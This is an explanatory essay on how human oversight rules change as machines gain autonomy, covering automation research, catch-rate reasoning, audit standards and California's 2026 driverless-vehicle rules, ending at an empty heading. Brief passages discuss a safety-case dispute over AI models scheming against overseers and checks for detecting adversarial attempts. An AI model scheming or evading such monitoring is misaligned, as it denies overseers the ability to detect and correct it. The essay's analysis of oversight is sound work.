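# How Human Oversight Rules Change as Machines Become More Autonomous, and When They Give Real Assurance

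## Oversight requirements, autonomy, and what it means for a rule to weaken

An oversight requirement is a legal or organisational rule that a person must supervise an automated system. Such rules cover driverless cars, drones, weapons, software that makes decisions about people, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The person's role varies widely. A company testing a self-driving car may put a test driver behind the wheel to watch the road, ready to steer or brake. When the same company later runs cars with nobody inside, the person on duty may be an office worker miles away who hears from a car only when it signals for help. Unlike the test driver, this worker won't learn of a problem that the car has failed to detect. California requires makers of self-driving trucks to begin testing with a safety driver on board and allows them to progress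 to driverless operation, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

The overseer is the person whom the rule assigns to supervise the system while it runs or to review what it has done. Autonomy is how much a system does, for how long and in how many kinds of situation, without a person acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, instead defines autonomy as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision. A closely supervised machine then has little autonomy by definition, even if it does a lot by itself. For example, a car that drives all day with a test driver who never touches the controls does as much by itself as a car with an empty driver's seat. Defining autonomy separately from supervision lets us ask how the duty to supervise changes as the machine does more.

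### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight is usually described by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself, but the person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system proceeds and nobody can intervene. Human Rights Watch applied these terms to weapons. An in-the-loop robot fires only on a human command, an on-the-loop robot selects and attacks targets while an operator can override it, and an out-of-the-loop robot selects and attacks them with no human input.

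Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test of whether the system would still produce an output if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed the output, the person is a switch and is on the loop. Two designs can look almost alike on a screen but fall into different categories. If the operator dozes off, a system that needs approval before carrying out its suggestion stops, while one that gives the operator a few seconds to veto carries on. A well-known scale of automation puts these designs at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, and Baum and Laux object that this hides a change in the kind of role the person has.

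One person can hold several of these positions at once. In their example, a driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop), can override the car's chosen route (on the loop), and cannot usefully intervene in emergency braking, which is over before a human could respond, though the driver may be able to set the braking system's sensitivity beforehand.

The labels also vary between institutions. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US policy directive on autonomy in weapons used "autonomous weapon system" for a category that includes weapons under human supervision. Human Rights Watch itself counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. Both usages show the weakness of the loop terms, which describe a person's position but not what the person can accomplish from it. Baum and Laux therefore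 reserve "overseer" for someone who has systematic preparation and a real chance to monitor, intervene and substantially reduce risk. On their definition, someone who must approve every decision but does so without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. They add that a well-prepared person with a veto may give better protection than a perfunctory one whose approval is required. The wider sense of "overseer", meaning anyone the rule assigns to the role, leaves open whether that person can do the job, which is usually the point in dispute.

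### From direct observation to an automated check

The loop terms also leave out how the person learns that something has gone wrong. Five monitoring arrangements differ on exactly this.

| Arrangement | What the overseer perceives | When the overseer can act |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | The system and its surroundings, first-hand | At once |
| Remote supervision | Whatever a data link carries | After the delay of the link |
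| Supervision by exception | What the system or an alarm brings up | Once the request or alarm arrives |
| Review of samples | Records of some of the system's actions | Usually after those actions have taken effect |
| Automated check | Usually nothing, because a program judges the actions | When the program refers a case, or at a later inspection |

Further down the table, the overseer relies increasingly on automated systems to report a failure. A test driver can see a pedestrian even if the car doesn't. Under supervision by exception, the overseer gets no alarm if the system that failed is also the one meant to raise it.

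When a reviewer checks only a sample of decisions, the size of the sample limits what the review can catch. If the reviewer reads one decision in fifty, chosen at random, no person sees the other forty-nine, however careful the reviewer is. Baum and Laux observe that periodic review normally corrects the system's later behaviour but does not change the decision under review, unless the organisation holds outputs back until the reviewer has finished.

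With an automated check, the main human contribution may come before the system runs, when somebody decides what the program should allow. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement. The overseer judges whether the limits on all future decisions are tight enough, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux suggest that this may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow each action, but they leave the full argument to later work.

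The arrangements are listed from near to far, not by safety. Many systems mix them. For example, a remote supervisor may watch live video from one vehicle while relying on alarms from others.

### Why better machines are harder to supervise

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that a more reliable machine is harder to look after. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. These faults are rare and strange, and the operator no longer does the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

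Loss of practice shows first in manual control. An experienced operator can shift a process to a new level with a few small movements, but one who is out of practice overshoots repeatedly and then cannot tell whether the gauges show a fault in the plant or the effect of the last correction. Takeovers usually come when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary running. The person taking over also knows less about what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person summoned by an alarm has no such time, and the office worker who takes a call from a stranded car is in much the same position. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment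 in training.

Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in the checking itself. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for the drift until it no longer can. This shortens the intervention window, the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and irreversible harm. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

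Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies and anecdotes. The evidence on attention is firmer. In 1943 Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. As *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts, he had observers watch a plain clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Bainbridge concluded from this work that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective watch on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Her claim is stronger than the results support, because the observers became less accurate but still caught some of the jumps. Even so, a partial loss of accuracy matters if the one important signal arrives in the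 second hour.

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, tired observers may lose the ability to tell a signal from background, become more reluctant to report one, or look away and think of something else. The practical findings are less contested. Mackworth found that a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, and a rule that only tells an overseer to remain vigilant is the same kind of intervention.

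In one experiment in the same review, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of trials with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 per cent. As these targets became rarer, observers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. This matters for oversight because a machine's failures become rarer as it improves.

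*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) studied a task closer to the overseer's actual job. Twenty-four adults sat at a simulated flight display. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and kept fuel tanks level by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The program caught 14 of them in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. When the program missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The experimenters told participants beforehand that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, and also told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks.

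The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the eleven later blocks, people with the steady program caught fewer of its misses than people with the changeable one, who were catching over 80 per cent after the fourth block. The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with the steady program improved but never reached the other group's level. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported on 40 people over two experiments. They also found that when the gauges were the only task, detection was very efficient and the program's steadiness made no difference, which matters for anyone assigning the work.

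These results support Bainbridge, with a complication. Participants monitored the program less well when it behaved the same way throughout, but in those groups their monitoring did not differ significantly between a program that missed two faults a block and one that missed seven. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. Even the better program, at 87.5 per cent, was far less reliable than anything a regulator would allow on a road. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would persist at 99 per cent and above, but they did not test this.

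Besides missing silent failures, an overseer can accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers had mostly studied this separately from complacency in monitoring until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the two together. The review found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they did at the flight display. Baum and Laux describe how the same weakness can develop more slowly. A hospital clinician who works for a long time with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate may come to judge danger the way the software does. The clinician can still override the software, but has partly lost the independent view that would give a reason to.

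### Three senses of "weaken"

People who disagree about whether an oversight rule has weakened may have different changes in mind.

The text of a rule may become less strict. In its January 2026 draft, the California DMV (2026), the state's motor-vehicle regulator, rewrote its definition of an autonomous test vehicle. The old definition required a human test driver or a remote operator, while the new one describes a vehicle capable of operating without a person's active control or monitoring. Relaxing one clause does not necessarily loosen the rules as a whole. When the department announced the final rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it described them as enhancing safety requirements, oversight and enforcement.

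A rule can weaken in practice while its wording stays the same. An official may still have to approve every decision, but click "approve" without reading. Bainbridge describes an industrial example in which managers made operators keep a written log to force them to watch the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The duty may also move from a person to a program or an organisation, as when a company stops asking users to approve each action of an AI agent and has a second program judge them instead. An early example was the use of alarms in process plants to take over monitoring that people did badly. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system failed.

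When a rule's text is relaxed, anyone can see the change by comparing the old version with the new one. When a rule is emptied in practice, its text stays the same, and the weakening shows only in what overseers do, for example in how many known faults they catch. When a duty is transferred, reviewers need to examine the program or department that now holds it.

None of these changes has to make anyone less safe. If a machine produces *f* failures in a given amount of use, and oversight stops a share *c* of them before they do harm (the catch rate), then *f* × (1 − *c*) failures get through, so a fall in *f* can outweigh a fall in *c*. In the flight-display experiment, one program caught 9 of 16 faults and another caught 14 with nobody watching. A person backing up the weaker program would have had to catch 5 of its 7 misses, about 71 per cent, just to match the stronger one. A rule requiring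 the weaker program and a distracted person would have been more dangerous than one allowing the stronger program to run alone.

But the formula counts every failure as equal and assumes that the machine keeps working at its usual rate. The faults that a good controller masks until it is too late to correct them may be few but severe. And in the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the program was switched off, so people had to handle all sixteen faults in each block after spending the previous hour and a half learning to leave faults to the program.

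## The difference between an oversight procedure and an oversight guarantee

A company can prove from its attendance records that a test driver sat in every one of its cars last year, but it can't tell from them how many failures the drivers would have caught. To learn that, it needs evidence of what drivers do when a car fails.

An organisation satisfies a procedural rule by performing a specified step, whatever the step achieves. The step may be keeping a driver in the seat, having a manager approve each decision, or sending the regulator a monthly log. An organisation that must keep a driver in the seat complies even if the driver is daydreaming.

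An oversight guarantee is a claim, backed by evidence, that oversight will catch and stop a stated class of failures, at a stated rate, under stated conditions. For example, a firm that runs delivery robots might claim that when a robot starts to cross a road against the lights, a remote supervisor stops it before it reaches the traffic at least 90 per cent of the time. The claim would apply only while each supervisor watches no more than two robots and the video delay stays under half a second. As evidence, the firm might cite 300 such crossings that it staged last quarter without warning the supervisors. If the delay exceeds the limit, the robot waits at the kerb.

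This invented claim has the five parts a guarantee needs: the failures covered, the catch rate, the conditions, the evidence, and what happens when the conditions lapse. It does not cover a robot that blocks a wheelchair user on the pavement. The fifth part is easy to leave out, but without it, a robot on a two-second delay would keep driving under the same supervisor, with the same entries in the shift log, and nobody would know the catch rate.

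An oversight guarantee is a claim that, for a class of failures *F* and conditions *K*, P(stopped before harm | failure in *F*, conditions *K*) ≥ *c*. The number *c* can be low. For example, a claim of "at least 10 per cent", with good evidence, is a guarantee of weak oversight. "Trained staff monitor our robots at all times" is not a guarantee, because it describes a procedure without giving a lower bound on this probability.

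Guarantees about people and complex machines are almost always probabilistic. A person may catch a fault one day and miss the same fault the next, and nobody can list every situation that a complex machine will meet. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping AI agents within limits, argues that a promise of zero violations is difficult to support because agents' behaviour varies from run to run. One alternative in the survey is a monitor with a statistical bound that relates the number of observed runs to the probability of a false alarm. Such bounds normally hold only if future runs resemble the observed ones.

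A catch rate means little unless the overseer also keeps false alarms to a tolerable rate. An overseer who stops the machine every minute will catch nearly every failure but make the machine useless.

A recent dispute over a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, shows the difference between assuming that oversight works and guaranteeing it. Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge. The argument relied on the claim that the company's oversight works at least as well on AI systems as on human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that this claim was "asserted, not demonstrated". AI systems can act faster than employees and produce more than people can review, and many copies of one model may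 fail in the same way at once.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a safety case for a company named RobotCorp had inherited the same assumption. Its developers withdrew the assumption because it contained no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with a claim that the checking regime detects at least *E* of the attempts that a stated kind of adversary would make, at a false-positive rate the development team can work with. This claim has the form of a guarantee, but it needs a number for *E* and evidence for that number to become one.

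### The chain behind a catch rate

For oversight to stop a failure, four things must happen in order. The failure must be visible to the overseer, whether through a windscreen, a video feed or a written record. The overseer must recognise it as a failure. The overseer must be able and willing to act, which takes authority, skill and a readiness to accept the consequences of stopping. Finally, the action must work within the intervention window.

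*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written after a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, sets out nearly the same sequence. It divides recognition in two, because an overseer can notice a warning sign and still misread it. It also counts willingness as part of ability, and willingness depends partly on whether overseers feel responsible for the outcome.

The catch rate is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links having held:

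*c* = P(visible) × P(recognised | visible) × P(acts | recognised) × P(works in time | acts)

Suppose the four links hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Each link is more likely than not to hold, but the product is about 0.41, so this oversight catches fewer than half of failures. The table shows the effect of making one link perfect and leaving the others unchanged.

| Link made perfect | Catch rate |
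|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Visible (0.95 to 1) | 43% |
| Able and willing to act (0.9 to 1) | 46% |
| Works in time (0.8 to 1) | 51% |
| Recognised (0.6 to 1) | 68% |

A firm that bought better cameras until its overseers could see every failure would raise its catch rate by two percentage points. The catch rate cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest link, so with recognition at 0.6 it cannot rise above 60 per cent, however much the other links improve. A catch rate of 90 per cent would require each of four equally reliable links to work about 97 per cent of the time.

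The word "conditional" in the formula matters because people often make the mistake of multiplying two overall averages. Suppose half of a machine's failures are sudden and glaring, and the other half are slow and subtle. Overseers recognise 90 per cent of the sudden failures and 30 per cent of the slow ones, or 60 per cent overall. Their interventions would come in time for 60 per cent of the sudden failures and all of the slow ones, or 80 per cent overall. Multiplying these averages gives a catch rate of 48 per cent, but the true rate is 42 per cent because most of the failures that overseers recognise are sudden ones, where intervention often comes too late. A company that tests recognition and stopping in separate exercises can overestimate its catch rate in this way.

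Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured a chain of this kind in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing the work over. The researchers had warned all participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

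Of 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect, 65 included some checking beyond the required check. In 40, the participant examined a risk that was relevant to the task. In 35, this produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 the participant understood that evidence. Participants then fixed the defect in 26 attempts and fixed it by other routes in two more, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39 per cent.

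Most failures came from participants who checked the agent's work but didn't check anything relevant to the error. Participants often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code failed to subtract refunds from a bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. But the code would pass a test with a cancelled charge, so a participant could test carefully and still have no chance of finding the error.

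The participants did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more. The share who made at least one extra check barely changed, from 92 to 91 per cent, while the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. An inspector enforcing a rule that users must make a further check would have found almost the same compliance in both rounds. This is fairly direct evidence that the catch rate can change while compliance stays almost the same, though it comes from a laboratory study with planted defects. The 39 per cent figure is specific to those defects, and the share fixed ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another.

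An oversight rule usually secures one of the several things that oversight depends on. Requiring a driver to sit in the car provides a view of the road, for example, and requiring a stop button provides a means of acting. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) sketches a checklist that auditors might use for the European Union's AI Act. Its items include whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias. An auditor could tick both without finding out whether the overseer notices errors.

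The Act itself covers more of the chain. Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and halt it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) matches these provisions to conditions for effective oversight. To override or halt a system, an overseer needs self-control and causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does. The overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to make those choices. However, Article 14 sets no value for any link in the chain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating oversight by measuring detection, the quality and timing of interventions, the overseer's mental load and how well the system recovers, rather than by checking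 for an approval button.

### Rules, standards and audits

An oversight procedure and an oversight guarantee differ in what the organisation has to show. This difference is easy to confuse with the legal distinction between rules and standards, which concerns how precisely the law describes a duty and who fills in the detail. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court or regulator to judge the conduct afterwards.

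Both precise rules and looser standards can apply to either procedures or results. "A supervisor must sign every decision" is a precise rule about a procedure, while "a supervisor must review decisions with due care" is a standard about one. A supervisor could satisfy either and still miss every error. A law could also set a precise rule about results, such as requiring a firm to show that its overseers stop 95 per cent of a listed class of errors. To comply, the firm would need a guarantee. Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system is a standard that points towards results, but it doesn't specify a class of failures or a rate. Langer and colleagues warn that unless testable standards follow, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could justify whatever it had done as the best available option.

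Financial auditors come closer to the idea of a guarantee. They examine a company's controls, such as a requirement that a second employee approve large payments, and ask three questions about each one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, treats these questions separately in its rules because the answers can differ.

An auditor tests a control's design by asking whether it could prevent or detect material errors or fraud if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, a control has been implemented if it exists and the company is using it. Under *AS 2201*, the auditor tests operating effectiveness by determining whether the control works as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so effectively. Asking staff is the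 weakest form of evidence under *AS 2201* and is never enough on its own. The auditor can get progressively stronger evidence by watching staff work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which is the strongest test.

A legal commentary on Mondaq applies this distinction to AI policies that promise "human review". It separates the written promise from the mechanism that makes the review happen and from the records that show it happened. If a reviewer has the formal power to reject outputs but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day, the promise is true but the mechanism is weak. Good records would not strengthen the mechanism, because a company can thoroughly document a control that does not work.

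A procedural rule corresponds roughly to what auditors call implementation, meaning that the step exists and people perform it. Operating effectiveness is a much stricter standard, but an auditor can reach a favourable opinion on it without estimating what share of errors the control catches. The PCAOB expects reasonable rather than absolute assurance, accepts that an effective control may sometimes deviate from its design, and allows auditors to judge a weakness without putting a percentage on it. That may be adequate for payments, where repeating the calculation usually shows whether the first answer was right, but it works less well for an overseer's judgement. A second reviewer with the same blind spot as the first will reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make the control look sound.

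### Hard cases

Baum and Laux distinguish between a gate, an overseer whose action the process needs, and a switch, an overseer who can only correct the process. They call the gate's involvement constitutive and the switch's corrective. An inspector can usually establish constitutive involvement from how the system is built. Corrective involvement is harder to observe, because an overseer who watches closely and rightly leaves the system alone has no effect on that output. Baum and Laux point out that such watching still matters, since the overseer would have stopped a defective output. A guarantee is a claim about what would have happened if the output had been defective, so a log of actual events cannot establish it without evidence from real or staged failures.

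Suppose a manager approves every loan decision without opening the file, and no decision can go out without that approval. The approval is a procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that bad decisions will be caught, because the manager can't recognise one without opening the file. It does reliably ensure that the process stops if the manager is absent and that a named person has accepted responsibility. If the rule was meant to achieve only those effects, it works, but it misleads people who take the signature as a sign that somebody looked at the file.

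Suppose a factory arm has an emergency stop button beside it. If the arm can swing into a worker within a fifth of a second, nobody will press the button in time, so the catch rate for that failure is practically zero. If the arm drifts out of position over several minutes, an attentive operator may catch the fault nearly every time. The button satisfies the same rule in both cases, but it could support a guarantee only for drift. Baum and Laux's test gives a matching result, since the operator holds a corrective position only towards drift.

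Requiring two people to each turn a key before a machine will start is a procedure that can also carry a guarantee. Neither person can start the machine alone. If the locks are too far apart for one person to reach, and nobody holds both keys, the arrangement will stop almost every attempt by a lone employee to start the machine without permission. An engineer can test those conditions. If a mistaken order reaches both key-holders, whether the machine starts depends on their judgement. If each would independently refuse 41 per cent of mistaken orders, together they would stop 1 − 0.59², or about 65 per cent. If the second person turns the key because the first one did, the figure stays at 41 per cent.

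Article 14 has a provision of this type for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate. The 65 per cent depends on the two people checking independently, which is why the word "separately" matters. The provision sets no required detection rate, so it remains a procedure until somebody measures what the two people catch.

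A device that cuts a vehicle's motor at 20 kilometres an hour without human involvement can support a stronger guarantee than any of the human arrangements above. The guarantee is that the motor will not drive the vehicle faster than 20. It might depend on a working speed sensor and an untampered controller, and engineers can test the device thousands of times. It does not cover a vehicle that hits a pedestrian at 15 or runs away downhill. A law that requires manufacturers to fit limiters is procedural, and a manufacturer that fits a faulty one may still comply with the law's wording.

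Nobody supervises the vehicle in this case, so the limiter would not satisfy a requirement for human oversight. Whether a person is involved depends on who can change the limit. Baum and Laux treat a setting that nobody can change during the system's life as part of its design. If a fleet manager sets the limit for a particular site, looks at how the vehicles behave and revises it, the manager's involvement is anticipatory, which Baum and Laux class as corrective.

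A senior radiologist who checks an AI system's scan readings may catch nearly every error. But if nobody has measured the catch rate, nobody can guarantee it, because a guarantee needs evidence that other people can examine. A hospital rule that requires the radiologist's review therefore establishes an oversight procedure but not a guarantee, even if the review works very well.

The radiologist's own confidence is a poor substitute for measurement. In 34 of the 43 attempts in the coding experiment where participants left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Expertise probably helps, since the advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and the beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A clean record is not much better evidence than confidence, because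 if the AI system rarely errs, a reviewer can go years without a disaster and without ever having faced a hard case.

The hospital's expert may well protect patients better than a mediocre reviewer whose catch rate is known to be 60 per cent, so the hospital need not replace the expert. But without a known catch rate for the expert, the hospital could not tell a patient how much better the protection is, and it would have no figure to compare against if the expert grew tired, took on twice as many scans or retired.

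## California's move from a driver in the seat to a remote assistant

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued three main versions of its rules for self-driving cars since the state legalised testing in 2012. The first took effect in September 2014 and allowed companies to test a car only with a test driver in the driver's seat, able to take over at once. The second, from April 2018, let companies run cars with nobody in that seat and gave a remote operator the job of supervising test cars. The third, which the department approved on 28 April 2026, replaces the remote operator with two jobs, remote driver and remote assistant.

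Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, and nearly half of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### What happened to the duty to watch

California's rules still set duties for test drivers because companies still begin testing with a driver on board. The 2018 edition of California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* required the test driver to be in the vehicle's driver's seat, "monitoring its operations" and able to take physical control in a failure or other emergency. The 2026 edition is more detailed. It requires the driver to be able to take over immediately, and the manufacturer must expect the driver to monitor the surroundings and supervise both the vehicle and its driving system. The DMV explained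 in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wanted to clarify these tasks because they are essential to safe testing.

The 2018 prohibition applied if the driver was not monitoring the car, while the 2026 prohibition applies if nobody in the driver's seat is "tasked with supervising" it. That wording alone would allow an inattentive driver, as long as supervising the car was their job. Another provision in the 2026 rules mostly prevents this by requiring the driver either to have situational awareness or to be actively monitoring the car and ready to take control.

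For cars without a driver, the 2018 rules relied on a remote operator. They defined a test vehicle as one that drives itself but needs a test driver or remote operator "to continuously supervise" its driving. The remote operator was someone outside the driver's seat who "engages and monitors" the car and can talk to its occupants. The manufacturer had to provide a communication link that reported the car's location and status, and certify that it would monitor the car continuously.

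The California DMV's 2018 definition said that a remote operator "may also have the ability" to drive the car or bring it to a low-risk state. The operator's main duty was therefore to watch, and the ability to intervene was optional.

A crash in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, shows how little time a remote operator may have to react. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators found that a rounding error had shut down the car's driving system and that the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. In that time, a remote operator would have had to notice the shutdown, understand it and get a command to the car. An alert driver in the seat would have had a better chance of reacting in time. When the DMV restored the company's permit in 2022, it required a safety driver.

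The final 2026 text keeps the January draft's definition of an autonomous vehicle as one "capable of operating without the active physical control or monitoring by a natural person" in the conditions for which its maker designed it. A test vehicle is an autonomous vehicle that a company is testing. The wording about continuous supervision by a test driver or remote operator is gone.

This change is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The old definition fit driverless testing poorly, since it would have excluded a car that needed no supervision. And before 2026, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers cars that have left the testing programme, appears to have already defined autonomous vehicles in much the same way as the new wording does.

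Even if a car is defined as capable of running unwatched, the law can still require someone to watch it. The final text keeps part of that duty. A manufacturer that wants to test without a driver must certify that it has "a system and process" for continuously monitoring the car's "status and functionality" and its link with remote staff. It must also describe how it will do this and which data it will monitor. The 2026 edition of California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the same requirement for driverless cars in regular service.

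California's rules still require continuous monitoring, but no individual has to do it. A manufacturer could monitor its cars' status and functionality by assigning people to watch live video from every car, or by running software that checks each car's sensors, computers and connection and alerts a person when something looks wrong.

The two arrangements would catch different failures. Software that monitors the car's condition will probably detect a broken sensor. But if the equipment works and the car mistakes a person lying in the road for debris, the software may report no fault before the collision. Someone watching the video might see the person. The 2018 definition called for supervision of the driving itself, which, as written, would cover both cases.

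### Remote driving and remote assistance

The 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, or gives it a new goal, while the car continues to drive itself. An assistant can also tell the car to come to a safe stop.

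Suppose a robotaxi stops in front of a fallen branch. A remote driver would steer it around the branch. A remote assistant might permit the car to use the opposite lane, and the car would plan the path, check for traffic and decide when to go. If the video lags by a second, the remote driver is steering by an outdated picture. The assistant's advice may also be outdated, but the car can still react to a cyclist who has appeared in the meantime.

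Tesla has said that its remote staff can take over a car at low speed. Low speed gives the operator more time to react and reduces the harm from a mistake, but under California's definitions this would still be remote driving rather than remote assistance, because a person is controlling the car's movement in real time and the definition has no minimum speed.

The table compares the two jobs with the one they replaced. The 2018 entries come from the definition above and from the California Code of Regulations' *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver*.

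| | Remote operator (2018) | Remote driver (2026) | Remote assistant (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Monitors the car | Drives it in real time, wholly or partly | Gives information, advice or new goals |
| Approval | Manufacturer certifies training and licence | Individual state permit | No individual permit |
| Licence | Right class for the vehicle | Right type for the vehicle, with a valid licence for the past three years | Any valid driver's licence |
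| Driving record | Test drivers' requirements waived | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Enough to perform the duties safely | Training and certification for each type of driving task | Training and certification for each type of request |
| Power to immobilise the car | Optional | Required | Required |

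Companies that use remote drivers must also assess the risk of fatigue and describe how they will reduce it. The section on assistants does not require this, but it does require companies to describe how they decide the number of assistants to have available. Assistants who spend a shift answering requests may be less likely to lose attention than people watching a quiet display, but they can still get tired and give bad advice.

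Both kinds of remote worker must be able to bring the car to "a controlled stop in its current travel path" and keep it there. This is an improvement on 2018, when the ability to stop the car was optional. But it is a crude control, because a car that stops in its lane may block a fire engine or be left standing on a railway crossing.

To catch a failure that the car itself has missed, someone has to be watching the car and have the means to stop it. Neither version of the rules requires both of the remote person. The 2018 version required that person to watch the car but not to have the means to stop it, while the current version requires the means to stop it but no longer requires watching.

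The new rules do make companies disclose more about the link between the car and the remote assistant. A company's safety case for driverless testing must give the average and maximum delay on that link and describe how the company tested that its operations can cope with that delay. The company must also explain what the car will do if the link fails. These requirements cover two parts of an oversight guarantee, the conditions under which it holds and what happens when those conditions lapse. But the California DMV sets no maximum delay in the testing rules and does not ask what share of failures the assistants stop.

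### The permit that remote assistants do not need

The California DMV had proposed individual permits for remote assistants too, but dropped the idea after comments from the industry. The department says it received complaints that its proposals did not match industry standards for the roles and responsibilities of remote assistants and remote drivers. In response, it aligned its definitions of both roles with J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines common terms for automated driving.

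That explains the new definitions better than it explains the missing permit, because engineering terms can distinguish assisting from driving but can't settle whether a state should vet the people who assist. The better argument for treating the jobs differently is that an assistant's mistake can hurt someone only if the car's own driving system acts on it. If an assistant tells a car to proceed into a lane full of traffic, the system should reject the instruction.

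This argument depends on the car being able to tell good advice from bad, but the car asks for help when it can't judge the situation itself. If it can't work out whether a flooded street is passable and the assistant says it is, the car may have no basis for refusing. A clean driving record wouldn't necessarily make the assistant better at judging the water, but training for that type of request might, and the 2026 rules require it. The more serious loss may be that the state has no list of remote assistants like the one it has for remote drivers.

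The rules are a little unclear about permits and reporting for remote assistants. The California DMV's announcement of the rules referred to "permitting and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants", but the final text requires an individual permit only for drivers. Under that text, manufacturers must file a form to remove a remote assistant from their driverless testing permit, though they aren't required to list one in the first place. Companies with deployed cars must tell the department about "any changes to remote assistants or remote drivers", which could mean each new hire or only changes in how the company uses them.

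### Disengagement reports and what replaced them

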